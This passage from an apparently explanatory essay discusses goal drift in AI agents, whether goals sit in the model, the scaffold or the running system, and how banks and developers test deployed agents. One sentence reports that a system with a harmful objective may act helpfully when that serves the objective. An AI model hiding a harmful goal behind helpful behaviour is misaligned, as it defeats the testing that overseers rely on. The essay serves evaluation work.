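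A goal can also lose its influence during a long task, a problem researchers call goal drift. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their standing instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model they tested drifted to some degree. As the record of the task grew, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it.

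Drift is hard to explain if the goal is located only in the scaffold's text or only in the weights, because the behaviour can change while the instruction and the weights stay the same. The record changes, and so does the model's response to it. The running system is therefore the best candidate if "the agent" means whatever pursues the goal of a particular task. For a tendency that appears in many tasks and scaffolds, the model or one of its recurring characters is a better candidate.

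This behaviour is consistent with Barandiaran and Almendros's view, since they do not deny that language models behave as if they had purposes. They disagree with the other positions mostly about whether an agent must maintain itself and set its own standards. Predicting whether the system will hold the right seat does not require settling that question.

### Testing models and testing whole systems

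A bank that plans to use an agent should test it with the exact model, scaffold and instructions it will deploy. The results on banking rules show that a score for the same model in another scaffold may be misleading. If the bank later changes any of the three, it should test again.

Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing models by running them all in the same scaffold or in several, and using several is better. Liu and Han add that every comparison needs reruns. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

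A developer who releases a model for others to build on cannot test every future system. Testing the model in only one scaffold could miss dangerous abilities that a better one would bring out, so the developer should include the strongest scaffolds available. Good results on ordinary tasks are not enough to show that a system is safe because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with a harmful objective may behave helpfully when that serves the objective.

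Testers can find where an unwanted goal comes from by changing one thing at a time, as in the exchange test. Suppose the flight agent keeps choosing a particular airline even when it costs more. If the preference remains when the same model runs in other scaffolds with new instructions, it probably comes from training, and the developer may have to retrain the model. If it disappears, the cause may be a line in the prompt, an old note or the order in which the search tool lists flights, and a programmer can correct it without changing the model.
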